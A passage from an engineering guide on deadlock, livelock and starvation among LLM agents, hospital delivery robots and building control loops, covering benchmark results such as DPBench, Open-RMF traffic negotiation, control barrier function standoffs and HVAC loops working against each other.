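Software usually breaks a deadlock by choosing one agent as the victim, undoing its work, releasing its locks and making it start again. Lyu and colleagues tested this with pairs of language-model agents, running ten trials on each of ten combinations of conflicting office and server tasks. The agents had to obtain locks, which ordinary code enforced. Trials averaged 0.81 deadlocks. Both agents tended to read widely at the start, which gave them shared read locks on the same items. When each then needed to change something the other had read, neither could proceed.

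In one trial, one agent was repairing faulty services while the other prepared a new release of one of them. They deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The detector chose the second agent as the victim and restarted it, and it then had to wait for the first to finish. The result was correct, but the run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other. Lyu and colleagues chose the tasks because they conflicted, so deadlocks would be rarer in ordinary work. But the test shows that putting locks in code doesn't prevent deadlock without a rule about the order in which agents take them.

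CoAgent ranks the agents before they start, then lets them all work at once. When an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, the later one receives a notice and repairs its plan. Notices go only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones, so no cycle can form. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, although in five of 100 trials an agent misjudged whether a notice mattered.

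CoAgent needs a prepared way to undo almost every action. An action that cannot be undone has to wait until all earlier-ranked agents have finished. Many actions in a building cannot be undone, so CoAgent would probably lose much of its speed gain there. One stalled robot could also hold up every robot ranked after it.

Undoing a robot's work means driving it somewhere else, which requires free space. In the lift example, B can back into the corridor if nobody is behind it. Otherwise the lift can take A down to the second floor, where A gets out if the lobby is free, and then return for B. The engineer should write both manoeuvres in advance and have the software check that the way is clear. If A's battery is flat, a person has to push A out.

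Waiting can itself be hazardous. A robot that stops in the isolation room's doorway lets infectious air escape. One that waits in a lobby may block an escape route, and a refrigerated medicine may spoil while its robot follows the rules. For each waiting place, the engineer should ask whether a robot could safely stand there for ten minutes, including during a fire alarm. Where the answer is no, the robot should reserve the space beyond before it enters. Detecting a deadlock afterwards would be too late. (Robots can also stall because their collision-avoidance software keeps making them yield, which the next section covers.)

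### Remedies that cause livelock or starvation

A timeout meant to break a deadlock can turn it into a livelock. Suppose two robots each give up their reservations after 30 seconds, wait ten seconds and try again. If they start together, they will also give up and retry together, and block each other again. Random delays make this less likely. If each robot picks one of ten delays at random, both will pick the same one in one round out of ten on average, and the chance of this happening four times in a row is 1 in 10,000. A fixed ranking that always makes the same robot yield is more predictable, but it may be unfair.

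Agents that keep correcting their plans can also fall into livelock. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and another must set *y* to half of *x*. If both numbers start at 8, the first agent sets *x* to 4. The second agent responds by setting *y* to 2, so the first sets *x* to 1, and the corrections never stop. If only the second agent responds to changes, *x* settles at 4 and *y* at 2.

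Choosing the robot that has done the least work as the victim minimizes the work lost, but it can cause starvation. After restarting, that robot again has the least work done, so it can be chosen in each later deadlock and never finish its job. To prevent this, the software should keep each job's original start time through every restart and never choose the oldest job.

Reserving everything at once has a similar drawback. A robot that needs the lift, both lobbies and the corridor may never find them all free, because robots with shorter routes keep taking one or two of them. Once its request has waited for a set time, the reservation software should stop giving those spaces to newer requests. The spaces will then stand empty for a while, but the waiting robot will be able to reserve them all and finish its job.

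### Language models at the dining table

DPBench, a benchmark released in February 2026, tests whether language models avoid deadlock when no outside software manages the resources. It uses the dining philosophers puzzle, in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs the forks on both sides to eat, and it puts them down afterwards. On each turn, it can take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds or wait. If all five take their left forks at once, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour to release the other, just as the robots wait for each other at the lift.

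The developers tested five models and a player that chose its moves at random. The standard prompt explained deadlock and asked the agents to avoid it, but it didn't tell them how. The agents could not send messages. The table shows the share of runs that ended in deadlock, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Player | Runs of each version | All move at once | Agents take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
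| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

When all the agents moved at once, four of the models deadlocked more often than random play, by margins too large to attribute to chance. The interval for GPT-5.2's deadlock rate overlaps widely with the random player's, so the test doesn't show which avoided deadlock better. A low deadlock rate also doesn't guarantee that agents eat often. Random play produced 0.30 meals per turn, compared with about 0.45 for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1.

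Symmetry probably causes the deadlocks. Five copies of one model see nearly the same prompt and situation, so they tend to make the same move, whereas players that choose at random seldom all reach for the same side at once.

### What reduced the deadlocks

The developers then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most often, with all agents still moving at once:

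| Change | Runs | Deadlocks | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last five turns | 20 | 90.0% (69.9–97.2) | 0.27 |
| Prompt with an ordering rule | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.73 |
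| Prompt to wait a turn or two at times | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.28 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.59 |
| Ten agents and ten forks | 30 | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 1.11 |

A single round of messages hardly helped because all five agents announced their plans at the same time, and none could respond to the others before acting. With three rounds, they could work out who should go first, but this took four to five times as many model calls. Agents' actions matched their stated intentions 76.2% of the time, so their neighbours couldn't fully rely on the messages.

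The ordering rule numbered the agents and made even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. This removes circular wait, just as reserving the lobby before the lift does. At a table of five, the rule produced the most meals of any change but shared them least evenly, so an agent could still go hungry without a deadlock. It scored 0.41 on the benchmark's fairness scale, where 1 means equal shares, compared with 0.69 for three rounds of messages.

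The 20 runs with the ordering rule may be weaker evidence than they appear. Every run had the same number of meals per turn and the same fairness score, to three decimal places. The agents probably played nearly the same game each time, so the runs provide little evidence of how the rule would work in varied conditions.

### How far DPBench can be trusted

The results support the claim that a better protocol can make up for a model's poor coordination, but not the developers' stronger conclusion that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. Under identical conditions, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the model, so the model matters too. The developers tested most of the changes only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One exception was the single round of messages. Llama 4 Maverick's deadlock rate was 93.3% with messages and 76.7% without.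 The intervals overlap, but there is no sign that the messages helped.

DPBench defines deadlock more broadly than Coffman does. It can count a run as deadlocked even when every agent is free to release its fork and so could end the standoff, whereas a deadlock in Coffman's sense would continue whatever the agents decided. The result is much the same for an engineer with two stuck robots, but the right fix may be different.

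Claude Opus 4.5 stalled in 60% of the runs in which agents took turns. In those runs, agents repeatedly waited or tried to take forks that weren't available, and none of them let go. About 36% of Claude's actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini. The developers counted these runs as deadlocks because no agent made progress, although they weren't the usual circle of agents holding one fork each. They suggest a prompt discouraging waiting would probably reduce such stalls. That could be dangerous in a building, where a robot told not to wait may enter an occupied space.

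Newer models have since replaced all five, and DPBench has no published results for them. Later work on related tasks suggests that symmetry is still a problem. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026) reports that two copies of a model do well in games where both gain by choosing the same action and badly in games where they have to choose different ones. Telling them they are copies can make this worse, because both may then follow the same reasoning to the same choice.

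*Theory of Scene* (September 2026) found the same pattern in a cooking game, where identical agents went to the same station and nobody prepared the ingredients it needed. Predicting what the other agents would do didn't solve the problem. In a game with a shared resource, agents that expected others to harvest it took that as a reason to harvest first. The similar prompt in DPBench may have worked better because it also advised agents to consider waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab a fork. In the September tests, agents did better when they worked out a division of labour from the scene at each step, so that they had different jobs. An engineer can do this more simply by giving each robot a fixed rank.

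### A rule in a prompt and a rule in code

An engineer could write "reserve the lobby before the lift" in the fleet agent's prompt, and DPBench suggests that a language model would usually comply. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such instructions offer only "limited and brittle guarantees", because they depend on how well the model follows them. Their position paper doesn't measure how often models break the rule, but their caution is reasonable because a low failure rate is easy to miss in testing. If a model broke the ordering rule and deadlocked in 1% of cases, 20 runs would still have an 82% chance of showing no deadlocks. In a clinic where robots compete for the lift 50 times a day, that rate would mean a deadlock about every two days. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the engineer would need about 3,000 independent runs without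 a deadlock.

The reservation software enforces the rule with a short test. It refuses a lift request from any robot that doesn't hold the lobby it will arrive in. The test applies regardless of which model sent the request or what its prompt said, so it still works after the vendor replaces the model. An engineer can check every combination of two robots, two lobbies and a lift, but can't check every reply a language model might give.

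The code can enforce the order only if robots can't bypass the reservation software. If the lift answers a robot's direct call, or a robot enters the lobby without a reservation, the software's record no longer matches where the robots are and what they are using. The lift controller should therefore accept robot calls only from the reservation software. A sensor in the lobby should detect any robot that has no reservation, and the software should then stop granting the lift until the lobby is clear.

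Language models' slowness is another reason not to let them manage reservations. Yang and colleagues note that a model may run for seconds or minutes before an action that takes milliseconds. If the fleet agent reserves the lobby and then plans the rest of the trip, other robots have to wait while it plans. It should finish planning before it sends the whole request to the reservation software, which can respond immediately.

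It is still useful to explain the rule in the prompt, because an agent that knows it will make fewer requests that the software has to refuse. Refusals should also give a reason. Yang and colleagues contrast a bare "please retry" with a message that explains the conflict so the agent can change its plan. In the clinic, the software might reply that robot A has the third-floor lobby for about two more minutes and that the waiting bay by the linen store is free. The fleet agent can then send B to the bay instead of repeating the request.

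## Moving robots through corridors, doors and lifts

Reservation software can assign the clinic's lift to a robot, but the robot still has to reach it through corridors full of people, beds and other robots. Two layers of software control that journey. The planning layer plans routes and times for all the robots, seconds or minutes ahead, so that no two need the same space at once. The local avoidance layer runs on each robot, reads its sensors many times a second, and slows or steers the robot when something comes too close.

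The clinic needs both a plan and sensors on its robots, because a plan can't include the moment a visitor steps out of a side room, and a robot's sensors can't detect another robot entering the far end of a corridor round the corner.

### Planning in space and time

Multi-agent path finding is the problem of finding a route for every robot in a group so that none of them collide. A common method searches through combinations of place and time. At each step of the search, a robot can move to a neighbouring place or wait where it is.

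Suppose the clinic has a service corridor 12 m long, too narrow for two robots to pass, and its robots drive at 0.5 m/s. Robot A will occupy the corridor from 10:00:00 to 10:00:24. Robot B will reach the other end at 10:00:10. The search rules out entering at once, because B would meet A inside. It then compares a 14-second wait with a detour that would add 20 seconds to the trip, so B waits.

The number of possible joint moves grows quickly with the number of robots. If each of ten robots can move in four directions or wait, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint moves at every step. A shortcut is to plan for one robot at a time, treating the robots that already have routes as moving obstacles. This is fast, but a robot planned earlier may take the only waiting bay when a later one needs it.

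*Advancing MAPF towards the Real World* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best algorithms can plan paths for hundreds of robots in seconds, but that they often use simplified models of how robots move, so their performance in real buildings is unclear. *WinkTPG* (Yan, Smith and Li, 2026) adds that robots can't directly follow plans made with such models. For example, a model might assume that a loaded robot can stop instantly.

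Delays also disrupt plans that rely on fixed times. If a bed blocks robot A for 30 seconds, robot B's planned entry time will be wrong, but a plan for B to enter after A has left will still work. *Interoperability Special Interest Group, 5 February 2026* (2026) describes a design of this kind for Open-RMF, an open-source framework that coordinates robots from different vendors. The planner sets the order in which robots use each shared place and gives each robot an area within which its own software can steer around obstacles.

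### How Open-RMF settles traffic conflicts

Open-RMF began in 2018 with funding from Singapore's Ministry of Health. According to the *Next Generation Open-RMF Roadmap*, hospitals, airports, malls, hotels and libraries have since piloted or deployed it. Each fleet connects through a fleet adapter, a program that translates between the vendor's software and Open-RMF. The adapters send their robots' planned routes to a central traffic schedule, which stores them.

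The engineer sets two distances for each robot. The footprint radius covers the robot itself, and the vicinity radius covers the space that other robots must leave clear. A conflict exists when one robot's footprint is due to enter another's vicinity. OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* and OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, both from the Open Source Robotics Foundation, describe what happens next:

1. The schedule notifies the fleets involved.
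2. Each fleet proposes the routes it prefers, and the others respond with routes that fit around them.
3. A fleet that can't fit around a proposal rejects it and sends back a set of routes it could follow, usually between 10 and 200. The first fleet must then find a route compatible with at least one of them.
4. A separate program, called the judge, chooses between the resulting sets of routes.

The standard judge treats all robots equally and minimises their total delay, which may not suit a hospital. Changi General Hospital in Singapore, for example, states in its published requirements that an urgent pharmacy delivery should override a delivery of drinks. An integrator can replace the judge with one that ranks tasks, and a fleet with an urgent job can then post a conflicting route to force a negotiation. The hospital should assign the ranks itself. If each vendor could declare its own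 jobs urgent, the ranks would soon mean little, as happens with BACnet priorities when every vendor picks a high slot.

Negotiations can fail, especially when many robots are moving at once. The robots then keep driving towards their goals and negotiate again a few seconds later if the conflict remains, according to an Open-RMF developer in the forum thread *Scalability of OpenRMF for large multi-robot deployments in dynamic environments (e.g., airports)*. They can often avoid each other in the meantime in an open hall, but in a narrow space the engineer has to design the navigation graph (the map of lanes the planner uses) with a way out of a pile-up.

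The developer also claims that every robot will eventually reach its destination, which is too strong. OSRF acknowledges that repeated failures can leave robots in a real deadlock. It expects the next negotiation to succeed because the robots' positions no longer change while the planner is working. That solves the problem of outdated positions, but negotiation will still fail if two robots meet in the service corridor and neither can reverse, because there is no route for them to negotiate.

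How much Open-RMF can do also depends on the access each vendor allows:

| Access to the fleet | What Open-RMF can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Choose each robot's path | Needs the vendor's full cooperation |
| Traffic light | Pause and resume each robot | Can't send a robot another way |
| Read only | See where the robots are | Other fleets must always give way |
| None | Nothing | Deadlock likely in shared spaces |

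OSRF allows at most one read-only fleet in any shared space. If there were two, neither would yield to the other, and avoiding deadlock would be "nearly impossible". An engineer should therefore settle the level of access before the clinic buys a second make of robot.

### Doors and lifts in the plan

The fleet adapter operates the doors for the robot. It tracks the robot's progress, signals the door to open, and sends the robot forward only once the door is open. When the robot is through, the adapter holds it there until the door has closed. This suits the clinic's isolation room because the robot can't drive off and leave the door open. As at the lift, the plan has to reserve the space beyond the door before the robot enters.

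Fleets with traffic-light access require more work from the integrator. *Feature and limitation of traffic-light adapter* explains that custom code can combine the pause and resume commands with separate messages to doors and lifts. This code needs its own tests because a mistake could send a robot forward before the door has opened.

A separate lift adapter passes on only the lift requests that won't disrupt robots or normal operation. According to OSRF's *Lifts (i.e. Elevators)*, it also cancels requests that bypass the adapter. The lift may already have started to respond before a request is cancelled, so the clinic's lift controller should reject them itself.

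Lift waiting times are hard to predict because people use the lifts too. The Robot Report explains that in a later release of Open-RMF, robots schedule their traffic only up to the point where they start waiting for the lift. This avoids reserving a corridor upstairs for a robot that may arrive five minutes late. The landing upstairs still needs a separate reservation, because without one the robots can end up in the lift-and-lobby deadlock.

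Open-RMF has an optional program for reserving places such as chargers and parking spots. Chakravarty describes it in *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets*. Each place has a queue. A robot that could use either of two chargers joins both queues and waits at a parking spot. When one charger becomes free, the program sends the robot there and removes it from the other queue.

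The building needs at least as many parking spots as robots, just as the clinic needs waiting bays beside its lift. The queues are first come, first served, so even a robot carrying urgent medicine has to wait its turn. The engineer also has to switch the program on, and a team that assumes it is already running might not notice the mistake until two robots want the same charger.

Chakravarty also describes a prototype that reserves places for set times, such as one charger from 3:00 to 4:00 or another from 3:20 to 4:20. It quickly checks whether all the requests can fit, then spends longer looking for the best arrangement. *Interop SIG, 06 August 2026* (2026) announced another prototype that takes reservations into account when choosing a robot's destination. On the roadmap, new protocols for doors, lifts and queues come after the rebuild of traffic planning, so a buyer in 2026 shouldn't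 count on having those protocols.

### What hospitals have reported

The closest real example to the clinic's lift is at Changi General Hospital. Wong (2022), in *New software enables different robots to communicate with each other*, reports that when the hospital started using robots in 2015, it had to build dedicated lifts that could communicate with them. Changi General Hospital's *Driving automation in and beyond healthcare* now describes one robot pausing as it approaches a lift lobby to let a robot of another make come out. This is good evidence that real products can coordinate around a real lift. The hospital's description doesn't include how often the robots stall or staff have to step in.

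Such a system can need a lot of work on the building. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (2022) describes a trial at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, where a robot took blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory. Software couldn't control two doors on the route, so the team built battery-powered devices with small motors to open them for the trial. One device swiped a key card, and the other triggered a proximity sensor. The devices ran out of power, and the exposed card was a security risk.

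The Tartu robot completed its deliveries, but Open-RMF had no way to make it wait in a safe place until a crowded hallway cleared. The team recommends detecting congestion and, wherever possible, giving each direction its own lane. Only one delivery robot ran in the hospital, so the trial could not show whether robots would block each other. The team had controlled two different robots together only in a test environment.

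Small errors in the connections between systems can also stop a robot. The user report *RMF does not send a command to board the lift* (MrOCW) describes a robot that waited at a lift and never received the command to enter. The request named the floor "L03", while the lift reported its position as "L3". This mismatch may have caused the stall, but the report doesn't confirm it. Before opening, the clinic should send each robot to every floor and compare the floor names that the two systems use.

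Updates from the lift can also arrive too slowly to protect a robot in the doorway. TRL-RMF's *Lift and Doors Integration* describes an installation where the lift reports its state once a second. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers half a metre between reports, so the lift's own door sensors still have to stop the doors from closing on it.

Crowding is another limit. In *How to improve route navigation*, a developer tells a user whose robots share a tight grid of lanes that the team has not tested such a high density. The clinic's two robots are well within that limit, but a large hospital should simulate its busiest hour on its own map before buying more robots.

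### Two robots that never collide and never arrive

In *Suboptimal lane sharing between multiple robots*, an Open-RMF developer advises against relying on the robots' own sensors to keep them apart, even though plans can fail. Two robots that approach a doorway from opposite sides may avoid a collision but still be unable to get through. Researchers can calculate exactly how this happens when robots use control barrier functions, a common method of collision avoidance.

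A control barrier function is a number *h* that is positive when the robots are far enough apart and negative when they are too close. If *D* is the distance between their centres and *d* is the smallest distance allowed, then

*h = D² − d²*

The controller must keep the rate of change of *h* at or above −γ*h*, where γ is a positive number chosen by the engineer. The robots may approach each other, but the maximum rate at which *h* may fall decreases as *h* approaches zero. At *h* = 0 it may not fall at all, so robots that start far enough apart stay that way.

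Now suppose two robots drive straight at each other, each at speed *s*. The distance between them shrinks at 2*s*, so *h* changes at a rate of 2*D* × (−2*s*), or −4*Ds*. The rule becomes

*−4Ds ≥ −γ(D² − d²)*

and therefore

*s ≤ γ(D² − d²) / (4D)*

With *d* = 1 m and γ = 1 per second, the rule allows these speeds:

| Distance between centres | *h* | Highest speed of each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 8 m² | 0.667 m/s |
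| 2 m | 3 m² | 0.375 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.25 m² | 0.208 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.21 m² | 0.048 m/s |
| 1.01 m | 0.02 m² | 0.005 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m² | 0 m/s |

Robots set to drive at 0.5 m/s start to slow down when they are about 2.4 m apart. If they follow the speed limit once they are 2 m apart, they come within 1 cm of the minimum distance after 5 seconds and within 0.1 mm after 10 seconds. This prevents a collision but also keeps them from ever reaching their destinations.

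Tuning the controller doesn't prevent the standoff. Raising γ to 5 per second lets each robot drive at 0.24 m/s when they are 1.1 m apart, five times as fast as before. The speed limit at 1 m is still zero, so the robots would reach the standoff sooner.

### Why the standoff occurs in other layouts

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) show in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* that the head-on case follows from how such controllers work. Each robot starts with its preferred velocity, the one it would choose if it were alone. It then finds the closest velocity that satisfies a distance constraint for each neighbour, with each pair of robots sharing responsibility for staying apart. The result is the preferred velocity plus a push away from every neighbour whose constraint is at its limit.

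A robot is in deadlock when these pushes exactly cancel its pull towards the goal, which Grover and colleagues compare to a balance of forces. Deadlock can happen only if at least one neighbour is exactly at the minimum distance. If all of them were farther away, the rule would still allow a small step towards the goal, and the controller would take it.

The safe set contains every arrangement in which all the robots are at least the minimum distance apart. Deadlocks occur on its boundary, where at least one pair is exactly at that distance. Grover, Liu and Sycara had earlier found the same for robots that control their acceleration, using a safety measure that also accounts for speed, in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems* (2019).

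In every deadlock of this kind, the robots respect the minimum distance, so a test that looks only for collisions would pass.

Two robots can deadlock even if one heads for its goal more aggressively than the other. Grover and colleagues prove that this always happens when the robots start on a line with their goals and each goal lies beyond the other robot. The proof assumes perfect alignment, which is rare on an open floor. A small sideways push can often free the robots there, but they may get stuck again.

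In a corridor, the walls can leave too little room for a sideways push to work. If the clinic's robots are 0.6 m wide and must keep their centres 1 m apart, they need at least 1.6 m of clear width to pass side by side. In a narrower corridor, one of them has to back out.

Larger groups can get stuck in many more ways. Each pair of robots may or may not be at the minimum distance, so *n* robots have at most 2 to the power of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 combinations, which is 8 for three robots and 1,024 for five. Many are geometrically impossible, but too many remain for an engineer to write a separate escape rule for each. Deadlock also occurs outside simulations. In one of the 2022 experiments, three small laboratory robots stopped short of their goals, and someone had to intervene.

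### Four remedies and what they assume

One remedy lets the robots reach deadlock and then moves them out of it in a controlled way. Grover and colleagues use the geometry of the standoff to design an algorithm that needs no central controller and provably gets the robots to their goals while keeping the minimum distance between them. They demonstrated it in simulation with two and three robots and tested it on real, tabletop-sized Khepera-IV robots. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* that the theory holds for at most three robots.

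When people approach a doorway together, one of them usually slows down slightly, which avoids a standoff. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method for robots. Each robot predicts a deadlock from the geometry and adjusts its speed early, without exchanging messages with the others. The team tested the method on small racing cars, a wheeled Jackal robot and a four-legged Spot robot in a doorway, a hallway and a corridor crossing. These were the most varied physical tests of any of the four remedies.

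Chandra and colleagues list their method as deadlock-free without conditions, but it relies on a central auction to decide which robot goes first when two have exactly the same speed. Exact ties should be rare because motors and floors vary, but the robots in the head-on example above are tied. A fleet that uses the method therefore needs a connection to the auction, even though its robots normally coordinate without it. Changing speed also can't help two robots that have already met in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other.

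Avoiding deadlock can make robots less efficient if they take detours when there is no danger. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate a risk for each robot, which rises as other robots come closer and approach faster. When the risk is low, the robot heads straight for its goal. As the risk rises, the controller gradually shifts the robot's intended direction so that the pull of its goal no longer lines up with the push from its neighbour. They report simulations and experiments with real robots.

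The calculation assumes that each robot knows the positions and velocities of the others. Robots in a single fleet can share these over a network, but a robot from another manufacturer may not provide them. The engineer also has to choose the level of risk at which detours begin. Setting it too low causes unnecessary detours, while setting it too high may mean the robots react only when they no longer have room to turn.

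*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) uses a central controller to prevent deadlock. A table of yielding preferences specifies how strongly each robot should give way to each of the others, for example a linen robot to a medicine robot. The preferences influence the robots' speeds without fixing an order in advance. If the table and the controller's other settings meet certain conditions, the controller guarantees that the robots will not all stop before any of them has crossed.

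The required distance includes each robot's stopping distance, which is more realistic than a fixed margin. With braking of 0.5 m/s², a robot at 1 m/s needs 1 m to stop. The guarantee covers only identical robots in straight corridors that cross, not two robots that meet in one corridor. It also defines deadlock as a state in which every robot has stopped, so it doesn't rule out starvation, such as a linen robot that keeps waiting while a stream of medicine robots crosses. Rostomyan and colleagues report simulations of the method, including some in which robots fail, but no tests on real robots.

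| Remedy | Information or control it needs | Main limit | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape after deadlock (Grover and colleagues) | No central controller | At most three robots | Simulation and small laboratory robots |
| Early speed adjustment (Chandra and colleagues) | Own sensors, and an auction for exact ties | Can't free robots already facing each other in a narrow corridor | Simulation and three kinds of real robot |
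| Risk-based avoidance (Zhang and colleagues) | Other robots' positions and velocities | Depends on a well-chosen risk level | Simulation and real robots |
| Yielding preferences (Rostomyan and colleagues) | A central controller for all robots | Identical robots in crossing corridors | Simulation only |

### Choosing a method for the clinic

The service corridor still needs a reservation, whichever of these remedies the clinic uses. The clinic should reserve the whole corridor for one direction at a time, and a robot should enter only when it also has a place to stand at the other end. Early speed adjustment is the best of the four remedies for wider corridors and open doorways, where robots have room to pass and a failed prediction delays them by a few seconds. Before relying on it, the engineer should test it on the clinic's own robots with people walking among them.

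Local avoidance must stay on even when a robot has a reservation, because patients and visitors don't reserve space. The robot's software also needs a way to report to the planner that it is stuck, for example when it has a command to move but its avoidance controller has held it still for, say, ten seconds. If another robot is in the way, the planner can send one of them back to the nearest waiting bay. If a bed or a person is in the way, the planner should keep other robots out of the corridor and alert staff, since another robot would only block the way out.

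## Stopping control loops from working against each other

Two control loops can work against each other while holding both their rooms exactly at the setpoint, so nobody complains and no alarm sounds. This makes the conflict harder to detect than two robots stuck in a corridor, which someone will eventually notice.

Suppose the clinic keeps its pharmacy at 20 °C and the waiting room next door at 23 °C, and staff leave the door between them open. If 2 kW of heat flows into the pharmacy, the waiting room's agent has to supply 2 kW of extra heating while the pharmacy's agent removes 2 kW by cooling, and the clinic pays for both.

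The same waste can occur within one air system. A central unit cools the air enough for the warmest room, and small heaters then warm it again for the others. HPAC Engineering's *Rightsizing Laboratory HVAC Systems, Part 2* reports that measured equipment loads varied greatly between laboratory rooms, and that this variation led to simultaneous heating and cooling in simulations. Some reheating is deliberate, because chilling air and warming it again is a common way to dry it.

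Loops can also overcorrect in turn. Energy managers call one case "CRAC fighting", after the computer room air conditioners involved. One unit dries the air. According to Energy Star's *Make Humidification Adjustments*, a second unit nearby then reads the humidity as too low and adds steam. The steam warms the air, so the second unit must also cool it. The first unit now reads the humidity as too high, and the cycle repeats.

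### What measurements show

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Humidity Control in Data Centers* (2017) says it is "not uncommon" for one unit to humidify a room while another dehumidifies it. California's energy code now forbids simultaneous heating and cooling in computer rooms, according to Energy Code Ace's *10.4 Computer Rooms*. Such conflicts presumably aren't rare, since lawmakers banned one of them, but neither source gives a rate.

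The largest field study of building faults, *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023), doesn't give one either. It analysed fault reports from 3,660 air-handling units and 53,865 terminal units, the boxes that deliver air to individual rooms. On an average day, monitoring software reported a fault on 40% of the air-handling units and 30% of the terminal units. The most common fault, a mismatch between the supply-air temperature and its setpoint, appeared on 55% of air-handling units at some point. Control-sequence faults were common and persistent on terminal units.

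Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's (2023) list of fault types includes "hunting" (oscillation around a setpoint) and "simultaneous". But Crowe and colleagues counted faults by component rather than type, so their results don't show how many came from conflicting control loops. The software may also have raised false alarms.

Katipamula, Underhill and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of typical operational problems and energy savings opportunities*, examined control-system data from 151 US buildings and found that each of the top 20 problems affected between 23% and 74% of them. In the 69 buildings that made corrections, the median saving was 12% of whole-building energy use. Opposing loops were only one of many problems, which also included bad schedules.

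The clearest measurements come from single buildings, such as the Boston building described earlier, which alternated between heating and cooling all afternoon. EDSL, a vendor of simulation software, found two causes of simultaneous heating and cooling in another building's logs. First, the building's fan-coil units (small heaters and coolers with their own fans) tried to hold the temperature within 1 °C, with a gap of only 0.5 °C in which they did nothing, so they kept hunting, or swinging between heating and cooling. Second, setpoints differed between neighbouring spaces whose air mixed. The maintenance contractor proposed a wider gap, which would help with hunting, but units in two rooms with setpoints far enough apart would still work against each other.

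### Two agents and four numbers

A little algebra shows when two agents' corrections settle and when they run away. Let *u₁* and *u₂* be the agents' inputs, such as heating power, and *y₁* and *y₂* the quantities they control, such as the temperature rise in each room. If the effects simply add,

*y₁ = k₁₁u₁ + k₁₂u₂*

*y₂ = k₂₁u₁ + k₂₂u₂*

The gains *k₁₁* and *k₂₂* measure each agent's effect on its own room, and *k₁₂* and *k₂₁* measure the effects on the other's room. Each agent knows only its own target. One agent resets its input to hit its target, the building settles, and then the other agent does the same.

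Suppose agent 2's input is wrong by an amount *e*, compared with the value at which both rooms would be on target. Agent 1 sees the effect in its own room and compensates, which makes its own input wrong by −(*k₁₂*/*k₁₁*)*e*. Agent 2 then compensates for that, and its input is now wrong by

*−(k₂₁/k₂₂) × −(k₁₂/k₁₁)e = ρe, where ρ = k₁₂k₂₁ / (k₁₁k₂₂)*

Every round multiplies the error by ρ, so the corrections settle only if ρ lies between −1 and 1. (If both agents correct at the same moment, the error takes two rounds to change by a factor of ρ, but the limits are the same.)

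Take two adjoining rooms where each kilowatt warms an agent's own room by 1 °C. Agent 2's heater also warms room 1 by 0.4 °C per kilowatt, and agent 1's heater warms room 2 by 0.5 °C. Then ρ = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Now take two units in one large waiting area, each of which can heat or cool, and each of which blows towards the sensor that the other one uses. The effects on the "wrong" sensor are 1.2 and 1.25 °C per kilowatt, so ρ = 1.5. The table starts both pairs with an error of 1 kW:

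| Round | Error if ρ = 0.2 | Error if ρ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 kW | 1 kW |
| 1 | 0.2 kW | 1.5 kW |
| 2 | 0.04 kW | 2.25 kW |
| 3 | 0.008 kW | 3.38 kW |
| 4 | 0.0016 kW | 5.06 kW |

In the waiting area, one unit's output rises to full heating while the other's falls to full cooling.

If ρ is negative, the error changes sign every round. The clinic's isolation room could behave like this if one agent sets the extract fan to control pressure and another sets the supply fan to control airflow. Speeding up the extract fan lowers the pressure and draws more air through the room. The supply agent responds by slowing its fan, which lowers the pressure further, so the extract agent slows its own fan. These swings die out at ρ = −0.5, but at ρ = −1.5 they grow until a fan reaches its limit.

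Control engineers often use a related number, the relative gain. It compares an input's effect on its own target when the other input stays fixed with its effect when the other agent is busy holding its own target. The first is *k₁₁* and the second works out as *k₁₁*(1 − ρ), so the relative gain is

*λ = 1 / (1 − ρ)*

For ρ = 0.2, λ is 1.25, so the other agent cancels a fifth of each correction. For ρ = 1.5, λ is −2. The negative sign means that when the other unit is in automatic control, an agent that turns up its heat makes its own sensor read colder.

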